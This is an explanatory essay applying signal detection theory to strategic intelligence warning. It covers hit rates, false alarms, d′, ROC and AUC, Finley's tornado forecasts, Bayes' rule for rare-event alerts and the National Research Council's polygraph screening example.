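# Signal detection theory as a framework for strategic warning

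## Strategic warning and the four outcomes of an alert

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer tells a real event from background that resembles it. Engineers developed it for radar, psychologists adopted it to study perception, and doctors now use it to evaluate diagnostic tests. Its central idea is that an observer's record depends both on how well the observer can tell the event from the background and, separately, on how much evidence the observer wants before announcing it. A lookout who rarely shouts will raise few false alarms but will also miss ships, and you can't judge the lookout's eyesight from either the false alarms or the misses alone.

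Strategic warning is notice of a major, rare and harmful development, given early enough for leaders to change policy or posture. The classic case is an attack by a foreign army, and most of the literature comes from intelligence officers who worked on that problem. Governments tend to judge warning after a disaster, as either a success or a failure. But an agency that missed an attack may have had poor information, or it may have had decent information and a habit of waiting for more, and these problems have different remedies.

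### What counts as strategic warning

Cynthia Grabo, who had been a Pentagon warning analyst for thirty years, distinguishes strategic from tactical warning by time in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are already moving. It serves military commanders, who have almost no time to redeploy. Strategic warning is any judgement that reaches decision-makers early enough for them to take countermeasures and, ideally, prevent the attack.

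Jack Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, distinguished tactical from strategic warning differently. In his account, tactical warning concerns when, where and how an adversary will strike in a specific incident. Strategic warning concerns important changes in the level or character of a threat and need not name a date or target. Analysts report these changes so that officials can reconsider how ready the country is.

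These are only two of many versions. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the literature, consulted practitioners and found little agreement on what the terms mean. The handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's formal warning apparatus, puts strategic warning at months to years before the threat materialises, tactical warning at hours or less, and an "operational" level in between. Other writers classify warnings by the rank of the recipient. Proctor would drop the words "strategic" and "tactical" from common use, because a fixed time span lets an office dismiss any threat outside it, and because a threat that moves from distant to near can go untracked as responsibility passes between offices. He prefers to define warning as the mission of identifying, characterising, monitoring and persuasively communicating threats in time for a response.

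He is probably right about the office politics. The older distinction is still useful for measuring performance, because a leader who hears of an attack an hour ahead can take shelter but cannot change policy. The lead time needed depends on the threat. Proctor points out that a military attack may take months to prepare, while decisions about an emerging technology may involve research and budgets that governments must settle years in advance.

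### How an indications-and-warning office works

An indicator is an observable development that analysts expect to be more likely when the event is coming. American analysts began to write informal lists of indicators in the late 1940s, during the first Cold War crises and particularly the Berlin blockade. They called an observed instance of a listed activity an "indication", and the trade became known as indications and warning. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 led the US government to formalise this work. Grabo recounts that an interagency Watch Committee was meeting weekly within weeks of the attack. The committee lasted 25 years and had a full-time research staff for most of that time. The major agencies also set up alert centres with watch officers on duty around the clock.

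Analysts start with a list of indicators. For a possible invasion, they ask whether the country is mobilising, whether units have left their home stations, whether the army is requisitioning transport and whether it has imposed unusual security. They also need a description of normal activity, because most of these things happen to some degree every year. According to Proctor, writers who have proposed tests for a good indicator largely agree that it should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness matters most for telling signal from noise, because an activity that is as common in quiet years as it is before wars gives the analyst no evidence about whether war is coming.

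Analysts usually receive too many reports. Grabo describes crises in which they face rumours, cranks, planted stories, and items that seem to come from two independent sources but have a single origin. Political reports are harder to interpret than military ones because an attacker needs to take few political steps and can easily fake them. In 1941 Japan avoided political moves that might have pointed to an attack on Hawaii, whereas the Soviet Union was open about its concern over Czechoslovakia before invading in 1968.

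Analysts have to reach a judgement from this material before all the evidence is in, and Grabo insists that it is always a judgement of probability. The alert that follows is usually a series of reports that grow firmer as the indications accumulate, rather than one clear announcement. The Defense Warning Network formalises this with four watch conditions, ranging from an environment for crisis to an imminent crisis. Anyone scoring such an office must first choose which level counts as "the alert".

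### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

After that choice, every case has one of four outcomes. "Signal" means evidence produced when the event is coming or present, and "noise" means similar evidence produced when it is not.

| | Event coming or present | Event not coming or absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: warning of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | False alarm: the claim that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, 2002 |
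| **No alert** | Miss: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | Correct silence: analysts judge an Iraqi attack unlikely in late 1989, and none follows |

The two Iraqi entries in the bottom row come from a single line of analysis. Davis reports that in the year before the invasion, analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. The assumption that the country needed several years to recover from its war with Iran was so common that they rarely examined it. If "near term" means a month or two, the judgement was correct for most of that year and then wrong. If it means a year, the judgement was wrong from the start. So a scorer has to choose the unit of observation, meaning the case or period that gets scored once, before looking at the results.

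The warnings of the winter of 1939–40 are even harder to score. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, and a deputy of the German intelligence chief kept passing warnings to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Grabo calls these warnings valid when issued. Someone scoring them week by week would still record repeated false alarms, while someone treating the whole winter and spring as one case would record an early hit. By the time Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, the French and the Dutch had stopped believing the warnings and did not alert their forces.

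Sources disagree about which cases count as hits. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, cites an argument by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett that American intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the Tet Offensive, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence leaders did not widely recognise it because they were pursuing other policies. Yet Davis lists the 1950 attack on South Korea among the major failures to warn, and Grabo writes that it caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. The disagreement may be partly about the record, and it probably also comes from different definitions of a warning. For Grabo, a warning that does not convince the decision-maker is useless. That standard is reasonable for a government as a whole, but to measure detection, an alert has to count when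 the office issues it. Otherwise the score depends on whether the president listened, and I-told-you-so memoranda count as misses.

### Evidence, noise and the criterion

The table records only a yes or a no, although evidence varies in strength. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (Gary McClelland, 2011) describes the analyst's problem as deciding when the evidence is strong enough to justify an alert.

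Suppose an office keeps a list of twenty indicators for one country and counts each month how many are present. In ordinary months the count runs from 2 to 9, because armies hold exercises and governments quarrel. In months before an attack it runs from 7 to 16. Counts below 7 therefore occur only in ordinary months and counts above 9 only before attacks, but counts of 7, 8 and 9 occur in both. If the office alerts at 7 or more, it catches every attack but also raises false alarms in some ordinary months. If it waits for 10, it raises no false alarms but misses the attacks preceded by counts of 7, 8 or 9. A threshold of 8 or 9 produces some errors of both kinds.

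A plot of how often each count occurs would show two overlapping humps, one for noise and a higher-scoring one for signal. The standard model replaces the count with a continuous quantity *x* and the humps with two normal distributions. The criterion, *c*, is the amount of evidence at which the system gives an alert. The chance of an alert when the event is coming is then the part of the signal distribution at or above *c*, and the chance of an alert when it is not coming is the part of the noise distribution at or above *c*:

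H = P(*x* ≥ *c* | signal)

F = P(*x* ≥ *c* | noise)

Raising *c* lowers both numbers and lowering it raises both. To get more hits without more false alarms, the office needs better indicators or better sources, which push the humps apart. (The gap between their means, in standard deviations, is the measure d′, and the pairs of F and H that one gets by sliding *c* form the ROC curve.)

The assumption that the two humps are stable is less safe for intelligence than for radar. Electrical noise in a receiver has fairly stable statistics, but an enemy can deliberately move both humps. It can hide its preparations, which moves the signal hump down towards the noise. It can also keep more and more troops near the border and hold frequent exercises at high readiness until analysts treat all this as normal, which moves the noise hump up. Proctor cites Michael Handel, a scholar of military deception,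 who argues that because any report may be a plant, analysts must treat true and false information alike, so in effect there is only noise. That seems too strong, since analysts do detect some attacks. But an office still can't measure its humps once and rely on them permanently.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The four cells yield three rates:

- The **hit rate** (H) is the share of real events that were preceded by an alert: hits divided by hits plus misses.
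- The **false alarm rate** (F) is the share of non-event cases in which an alert was given: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences.
- The **false alarm ratio** is the share of alerts that turned out false: false alarms divided by all alerts.

The last two have nearly the same name but can differ greatly. McClelland gives the example of a company that screens 1,000 employees, about 2 per cent of whom use drugs. The drug test has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

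| Test result | Drug user | Not a user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Negative | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. The false alarm ratio is 49 out of 68, or 72 per cent. Both count the same 49 people. The ratio is much higher because users are rare, and it would fall if the company had more of them, even with the same test.

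Intelligence agencies have a practical reason to use the false alarm ratio in place of the false alarm rate. They can calculate the ratio, which is the share of alerts that were false, from a file of past alerts alone. To calculate the rate, they also need a count of correct silences, and hardly anyone records the months in which an office rightly issued no alert.

The percentage of correct answers cannot replace these rates. The drug test classifies 950 of the 1,000 employees correctly, or 95 per cent. A fake test that always came back negative would be correct for 98 per cent of them but would detect no users.

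### Detecting the present and forecasting the future

The drug test checks for something that is already there, while much strategic warning concerns things that have not happened yet. McClelland argues that one table can hold both, as long as someone eventually learns the truth. A weather forecaster estimates the chance that tornadoes will form and a weather observer looks for tornadoes that have formed, but a scorer can put both people's calls into the same four cells. The same applies to judging whether a country holds nerve gas today and whether its ruler will fall next month.

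This works for weather because a forecast does not affect a tornado, but a warning of attack may affect whether the attack happens. If leaders believe the warning and mobilise, and the enemy calls off the operation, the scorer sees an alert with no event and records a false alarm. Grabo makes a similar point about reputation, noting that successes go unnoticed because one can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Claims about a present state largely avoid this problem, since an alert does not change whether weapons existed when it was issued. For forecasts, a scorer would need evidence of what the adversary had decided before the alert, which often surfaces decades later or never.

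### From radar to Pearl Harbor to a scorecard

The theory began in military radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint trace was an aircraft. In 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published *The Theory of Signal Detectability*, a general mathematical treatment of the problem. They showed that an ideal receiver bases its decision on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the signal is present than if it is not. In the same year Tanner and Swets, with funding from the US Army Signal Corps, applied the approach to people trying to see faint lights. Green and Swets summarized the field in a 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

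Writers on intelligence used the vocabulary of signal detection before they used its mathematics. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter used "signal" for a sign that pointed to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory material around it. She argued that American officials had relevant clues in 1941, but that these lay among many others that pointed elsewhere and looked just as plausible at the time. Her book changed how people thought about surprise attack. It has no distributions, criterion or rates, and a study of one attack could not have supplied them, because Pearl Harbor counts as a single miss and provides no data on periods without an attack. The terms "signal" and "noise" also do not by themselves show the role of the criterion, which Grabo's remark on the same case illustrates. She thought that a judgement in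 early December 1941 of even a 10 per cent probability of attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led to the dispersal of the fleet.

McClelland's 2011 chapter, written for the US National Research Council, proposed adding the missing mathematics of signal detection theory. He observed that the public judges intelligence agencies by a few spectacular errors and gives them no credit when they are right not to issue a warning. A few isolated cases also can't show whether a new analytic method helps. He suggested that analysts attach a probability or a definite category to each prediction, and that separate researchers later score the results with signal detection measures. This would add almost no work for the analysts.

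The main obstacle is language. McClelland searched unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint formal assessments, and found that they seldom used the official scale of probability words. They more often used words like "could", which no outcome can contradict. Davis had already noted that neither the CIA's analytic directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of successful strategic warnings.

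McClelland's evidence that scoring improves performance comes from weather forecasting and hospitals. Dutch weather forecasters became markedly more accurate in the year after they received feedback on their probability forecasts. In American hospitals that joined a programme for monitoring infections, bloodstream infection rates in intensive care fell by 31 to 43 per cent during the 1990s. Neither case was a controlled trial, and hospitals had other reasons to improve. Both also involve frequent events whose results are known quickly, and McClelland concedes that intelligence forecasting is harder in this respect.

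The proposal looks sound for an agency's thousands of routine predictions, but it is harder to apply to strategic warning because there are so few events to score. Davis names five major surprises between 1941 and 1990. If a scorer had only ten attacks, counting the Korean War as a hit rather than a miss would raise the hit rate by ten percentage points.

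## Measuring how well a warning system tells signal from noise

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95 per cent of his forecasts had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into one table:

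| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6 per cent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time without studying the weather. The percentage can even rise when the forecasts get worse. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, considered what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin before each tornado forecast and issued it only on heads. He would have correctly forecast about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but his score would have risen to 97.4 per cent.

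Finley's forecasts were still better than chance. His hit rate was 28/51, or 0.549, and his false alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 0.026. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about two would have been hits instead of 28. By Stephenson's significance test, his result is about twelve standard errors from chance.

Later in 1884, the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed a better score, H − F. It gives Finley 0.523 and gives zero to anyone who always makes the same forecast. But it still depends on how readily the forecaster sounds the alarm, as the numbers below show.

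Percentage correct also misleads when the event is fairly common. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) compares two hypothetical medical tests on the same 1,200 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Test A finds 140 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 100 healthy ones. Test B finds 80 of the ill and wrongly flags 40 healthy patients. Both tests are right about 1,040 patients, or 87 per cent, but a doctor who fears missing the disease would want test A, and one who fears needless surgery might want test B.

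### How d′ removes the criterion

Suppose that the two normal distributions of the standard model have means μ₀ for noise and μ₁ for signal, and the same standard deviation σ. Write Φ(*k*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *k*. With the criterion at *c*, the two rates are:

H = Φ((μ₁ − *c*)/σ)

F = Φ((μ₀ − *c*)/σ)

The function *z* undoes Φ. It turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Applying it to both lines gives:

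*z*(H) = (μ₁ − *c*)/σ

*z*(F) = (μ₀ − *c*)/σ

Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula for d′:

d′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F) = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

The value of d′ doesn't depend on the criterion. If two offices have equally good evidence and one warns more readily, their hit rates and false alarm rates will differ, but their d′ will be the same. A d′ of 0 means that the system can't tell signal from noise.

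For Finley's forecasts, *z*(0.549) is 0.12 and *z*(0.026) is −1.94, so d′ is about 2.1. For Metz's tests, d′ is 1.8 for test A and 1.5 for test B. So if the normal model fits them, test A discriminates better than test B and is also less cautious, neither of which could be seen from percentage correct.

These estimates have wide margins of error. Stephenson gives Finley's hit rate a 95 per cent interval of ±0.13, which is wide because the rate is based on only 51 tornadoes. That uncertainty alone means d′ could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.4. No intelligence agency has a record of 51 surprise attacks, so estimates for strategic warning would probably be even less certain.

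### An example detector and its ROC curve

Consider a detector whose evidence has mean 0 in ordinary periods and mean 2 before an event, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Its d′ is therefore 2, close to Finley's. These are the results of setting the criterion at five different places:

| Criterion *c* | Hit rate H | False alarm rate F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
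| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 1.645 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.16 |

Peirce's score falls from 0.68 to 0.16 as the criterion moves from 1 to 3, although the evidence stays the same. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, makes the same point about percentage correct, using two imaginary people who take a memory test in which they have seen half the faces before and the other half are new. One person has the rates in the row for *c* = 1 and gets 84 per cent right, while the other has the rates in the row for *c* = 0 and gets 74 per cent right. A researcher who compared the percentages would conclude that the second person has a worse memory, when that person is only readier to call a face familiar.

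The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the criterion is so high that the detector never alerts and both rates are 0. The curve rises steeply as the criterion drops to 3, then 2, then 1.645. It then flattens and ends at the top right, where the detector always alerts and both rates are 1. As the curve flattens, each additional hit brings more false alarms. Moving the criterion from 3 to 2 adds 34 percentage points to the hit rate and about 2 to the false alarm rate, while moving it from 1 to 0 adds 14 points to the hit rate and 34 to the false alarm rate. A system that guesses has H equal to F at every criterion, so its curve is the diagonal.

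The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all of this in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case that preceded an event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not. For the example detector, the difference between the two scores is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. It is above zero with probability Φ(2/√2), so the AUC is 0.92.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that this interpretation needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. They used one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". If only the top rating counts as an alert, the reader has a hit rate of 0.65 and a false alarm rate of 0.03. If "probably abnormal" counts too, the rates are 0.86 and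 0.22. Each step on the scale gives another point on the curve. Hanley and McNeil also compared every abnormal scan with every normal one, 2,958 pairs in all. The abnormal scan was rated higher in 89 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, which equals the area under the curve drawn through the reader's points.

A warning office that kept a record of its watch conditions could do the same, with one point for each level of alarm. Finley's yes-or-no forecasts give only one point, so the rest of his curve is a guess.

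Hanley and McNeil also give a formula for the standard error of the AUC. For the example detector, with ten events and 400 quiet periods, the standard error is about 0.04, so a true AUC of 0.92 could easily be measured as 0.85 or 0.99. Collecting 4,000 quiet periods instead would barely reduce the standard error, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only ten events.

### When the two distributions have different spreads

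The derivation of d′ assumed that scores vary as much before events as in quiet periods. This assumption seems doubtful for strategic warning. Some attackers mobilise openly for months and others hide nearly everything, so scores may well vary more before attacks than in quiet months.

Under the normal model, plotting *z*(H) against *z*(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) collected curves from experiments on vision, memory for words and smells, and pigeons pecking at coloured lights, and from medical imaging, weather forecasting and lie detection. Straight lines fitted them well, but the slopes mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

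Suppose a second detector, the wide-signal detector, is identical to the first except that its scores before events have a standard deviation of 1.5. The slope is now 0.67. With the criterion at 1, 2 and 3, the usual formula would give d′ values of 1.67, 2 and 2.33. So d′ again depends on caution, although it was meant not to. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that a single pair of hit and false alarm rates isn't enough to detect this problem. Detecting it requires graded ratings, which give several points. Finley's d′ of 2.1 therefore depends on an assumption of equal spread that nobody can check from his table.

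Unequal spreads also make a simple cut-off slightly wrong in theory. For the wide-signal detector, a score below about −4.3 is more probable before an event than in a quiet period, so an ideal system would alert at extremely low scores as well as at high ones. A suspicious radio silence, for example, could produce such a low score. But these scores almost never occur in this model, and Swets thought such oddities were usually small.

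### Whether AUC is the right measure for rare events

Swets argued more broadly that every score calculated from one pair of H and F implicitly assumes a particular shape for the ROC curve. If a score measures discrimination, it should give the same value to all the points a system can reach by moving its criterion. But the points with equal percentage correct, or equal values of Peirce's H − F, form curves that look nothing like the ROC curves he found in real data. The ROC curve itself and the area under it avoid this problem. Swets eventually concluded that the ROC is the only measure of accuracy unaffected by the base rate or the observer's bias.

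The hit rate (H) uses only event cases and the false alarm rate (F) uses only non-event cases, so a lower base rate changes neither if the added quiet periods are similar to the existing ones. Adding easier cases does change the results. If an office started forecasting whether anyone would invade Iceland, it would add hundreds of periods in which it correctly gave no warning. Its false alarm rate would fall and its AUC would rise, even if its forecasts for difficult countries had not improved.

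There is also a more common objection. AUC averages the hit rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, and a system for rare events can use only a small part of that range. An office that made a judgement every week with a false alarm rate of 0.16 would raise about eight false alarms in a quiet year. If its government would not put up with that, then 84 per cent of the horizontal axis is irrelevant to it. The two detectors show how much this can matter:

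| | Example detector | Wide-signal detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hit rate at F = 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate at F = 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Hit rate at F = 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Average hit rate for F from 0 to 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Precision-recall area, if 1 case in 100 is an event | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The example detector has the higher AUC, but the wide-signal detector catches more events whenever the false alarm rate must stay below about 2 per cent, because some of its events produce scores high enough to exceed even a strict criterion.

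The last two rows show the usual alternatives to AUC. Partial AUC counts only the area up to the highest false alarm rate the user can accept, here 0.01. Dividing that area by its width gives the average hit rate over that range. A precision-recall curve replaces the false alarm rate with precision, the share of alerts that turn out true, and plots it against the hit rate, also called recall. Precision falls as the event gets rarer. In both rows, the ranking is the reverse of the one AUC gives.

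McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute many machine learning researchers' view that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever events are rare. Their proof uses each true event's score in turn as the threshold and records the false alarm rate. AUC is 1 minus the plain average of those rates. The precision-recall area uses almost the same average, but first divides each false alarm rate by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. That share is tiny at the top of the ranking, so errors there weigh far more than errors lower down.

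The choice between the two areas should therefore depend on which errors matter to the user, which rarity alone doesn't determine. If false alarms are very expensive, as when a drug company can afford to test only its few most promising molecules, McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area. If misses do great harm, as in screening for cancer, they recommend AUC, because the threshold will be low and the errors that matter are among events with low scores.

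McDermott and colleagues also show that the precision-recall area can mislead when the cases come from groups with different base rates. In one simulation, events made up 5 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of the other. Adjusting the ranking to maximise the precision-recall area improved the ranking mainly within the 5 per cent group, and with the more realistic of two procedures it made the ranking within the 1 per cent group worse. Maximising AUC improved the ranking within both groups. On real data, the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar, and the effect was clearer where the base rates differed more. McDermott and colleagues were worried about fairness between groups of people, but the same thing could happen with a watch list of countries. An office that tuned its system to the precision-recall area might get better at ranking the permanently unstable countries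 but worse at spotting trouble in the calm ones, where a surprise would probably be greater.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), published after their criticism, repeats the claim and cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier for it. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes a milder claim, that precision-recall curves are often more informative when one class is much larger than the other. This version is easier to defend. McDermott and colleagues themselves distinguish between looking at a curve, which can be very informative, and choosing between systems by the area under it.

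*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, also from 2026, rejects both AUC and the precision-recall area for applications where the user must limit the share of alerts that are false (the false alarm ratio). AUC doesn't control that share, since a small false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. The precision-recall area is based on the highest precision at each fixed hit rate, but a user with a limit on false alerts needs to fix precision first. The paper instead sets the largest tolerable false alarm ratio and measures the best hit rate attainable within it.

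The dispute would disappear if anyone had a perfect scoring rule. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking cases by their true likelihood ratio gives the lowest possible false alarm rate, and therefore the highest possible precision, at every hit rate. No other ranking can have a larger area under either the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve. Real systems only approximate this ranking, and different systems make errors in different parts of the range.

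Neither area seems adequate on its own for strategic warning. McDermott and colleagues use AUC because missing an attack is very harmful, but governments also tolerate few false alarms, which confines the office to the left end of the curve. The most useful figure is probably the hit rate at the highest false alarm rate the government will accept, reported with its margin of error and, if there are enough events to draw it, the whole curve.

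### Discrimination and calibration

AUC depends only on how a system ranks its cases. If an office halved every probability it had issued, its ROC curve would not change. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, therefore needs a separate check.

Stephenson describes the two checks as two ways of dividing the same table. Measuring discrimination means starting from what happened and looking back at the forecasts, which gives H and F, while measuring calibration means starting from the forecasts and looking at what followed. Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts (28 per cent) and 23 of his 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts (0.9 per cent). With the same d′, his calibration on this record would have been perfect if he had announced these percentages on the same occasions, but very poor if his readers took the word "tornado" to mean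 near certainty.

The odds of an alert when a tornado comes are easy to confuse with the odds of a tornado when an alert is given. Stephenson calculates an odds ratio of about 45 for Finley by dividing the odds that he gave an alert when a tornado came (28 to 23) by the odds that he gave one when none came (72 to 2,680). A guide to forecast verification by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains this as odds of roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm, but those odds were actually 28 to 72.

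A forecaster can also be well calibrated with no discrimination. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8 per cent of Finley's occasions, so someone who forecast a 1.8 per cent chance of a tornado every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to take shelter.

Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. If events follow an office's "60 per cent" forecasts only 20 per cent of the time, its readers can learn to read 60 as 20, but no relabelling can separate cases that the office scored alike. The correction may no longer hold if the base rate changes. If Finley had kept the same hit and false alarm rates in a season with fewer tornadoes, fewer than 28 per cent of his tornado forecasts would have come true.

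For very rare events, even the first correction is hard to learn. Suppose an office gives a 2 per cent probability on 100 separate occasions and is perfectly calibrated. It should expect two events, but it has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none and about a 5 per cent chance of seeing five or more, which would make it look badly complacent.

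## Why most alerts about rare events are false

Readers of an alert want to know how likely the event now is. Calculating that probability requires the base rate as well as the hit rate and the false alarm rate. When the base rate is low, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

Suppose an office judges *N* cases, and let *p* be the base rate. The event is coming in *pN* cases, and the office gives an alert in H*pN* of them. It is not coming in the other (1 − *p*)*N* cases, and the office gives an alert in F(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels *N*:

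share of alerts that are true = *p*H / (*p*H + (1 − *p*)F)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a yes-or-no alert. For McClelland's drug test, *p* is 0.02, H is 0.95 and F is 0.05, so the share of positive results that are correct is 0.019/0.068, or 28 per cent. This matches the 19 real users among 68 positive results.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the true alerts by the false ones gives:

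odds after the alert = *p*/(1 − *p*) × H/F

The first factor is the odds before the alert, and H/F is the likelihood ratio of an alert. In the drug test, the odds before the result are 1 to 49 and H/F is 19, so the odds after a positive result are 19 to 49. McClelland's example assumes that the company picked the employee at random. If the company had tested her because other evidence already suggested an even chance that she was a user, the same positive result would raise the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

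The example detector from the previous section, with d′ = 2 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, has a hit rate of 0.64. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of the event by about 13. If the base rate is 1 per cent, about 11 per cent of alerts are true. If the base rate is 0.1 per cent, only about 1.3 per cent are. For very rare events, the share of true alerts is nearly proportional to the base rate, so a tenfold error in the base rate produces almost a tenfold error in the estimated share. This is a problem for events that have never happened, because nobody knows their base rate.

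These figures are averages over all the detector's alerts, and readers can't tell from an alert alone how strong the evidence was. For this detector, a score of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times more probable before an event than in a quiet period. A score that just reaches the criterion of 1.645 multiplies the odds by less than 4 and raises a 1 per cent probability to about 3.5 per cent. A score of 3 raises it to about 36 per cent. If an office reports only "alert", its readers would estimate the probability at 11 per cent in both cases, so it should report the score as well.

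The same rule applies when the office issues no alert, with (1 − H)/(1 − F) in place of H/F. For the example detector this ratio is 0.38, so a month without an alert lowers an already low probability of 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

### What it takes for half the alerts to be true

A government might reasonably ask for alerts that are right at least half the time. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds before an alert are 1 to 99, so H/F has to be at least 99. The example detector reaches that ratio only if the office raises the criterion from 1.645 to about 2.9, which lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.2 per cent and the hit rate to about 18 per cent.

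If 100 of 10,000 cases are events, the original criterion gives about 64 hits and 495 false alarms. The stricter one gives about 18 hits and 18 false alarms, and misses about 82 events. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the criterion would have to rise to about 4.2 for half the alerts to be correct, and the detector would catch fewer than 2 events in 100.

The 18 per cent figure depends on scores varying equally before events and in quiet periods. The wide-signal detector, whose scores vary more before events, would still catch only about 31 per cent of events with half its alerts true.

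Better evidence would also help, but the improvement would have to be large. To catch 80 per cent of events with half its alerts true, a detector with equal spreads needs a d′ of about 3.2 at a base rate of 1 per cent, and about 4 at 0.1 per cent. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, list d′ values from the literature on diagnostic tests: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago and 2.0 for the blood test for prostate cancer. They note that researchers rarely report values of 3 or more. There seems little reason to expect an intelligence office to exceed the blood test's 2.0.

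### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known calculation of this kind in security is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), published when the US Department of Energy was using the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The report compares two imaginary groups of 10,000 people taking the same test. One group consists of employees, 10 of whom are spies, and the other consists of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. The test has an AUC of 0.90, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8 if the spreads are equal.

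| Share of deceivers caught | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Suspects who fail | Guilty among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,606 | 8 (0.5%) | 4,800 | 4,000 (83%) |
| 50% | 345 | 5 (1.4%) | 2,670 | 2,500 (94%) |
| 20% | 41 | 2 (4.9%) | 1,019 | 1,000 (98%) |

A detective could therefore find the test useful, while a security officer using the same machine and threshold would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy. At the strictest threshold, the officer would have only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies would pass the test.

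Even these figures are too favourable to the polygraph. The laboratory studies that the National Research Council reviewed had a median AUC of 0.86, and nearly all of them asked about a specific incident, such as a mock theft. Screening questions are vaguer ("Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?"), so accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower. With an AUC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches 80 per cent of spies, the test would flag about 450 loyal employees for each spy it caught. This calculation assumes normal distributions with equal spreads. The council warned against taking the exact numbers literally, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any plausible ROC curve.

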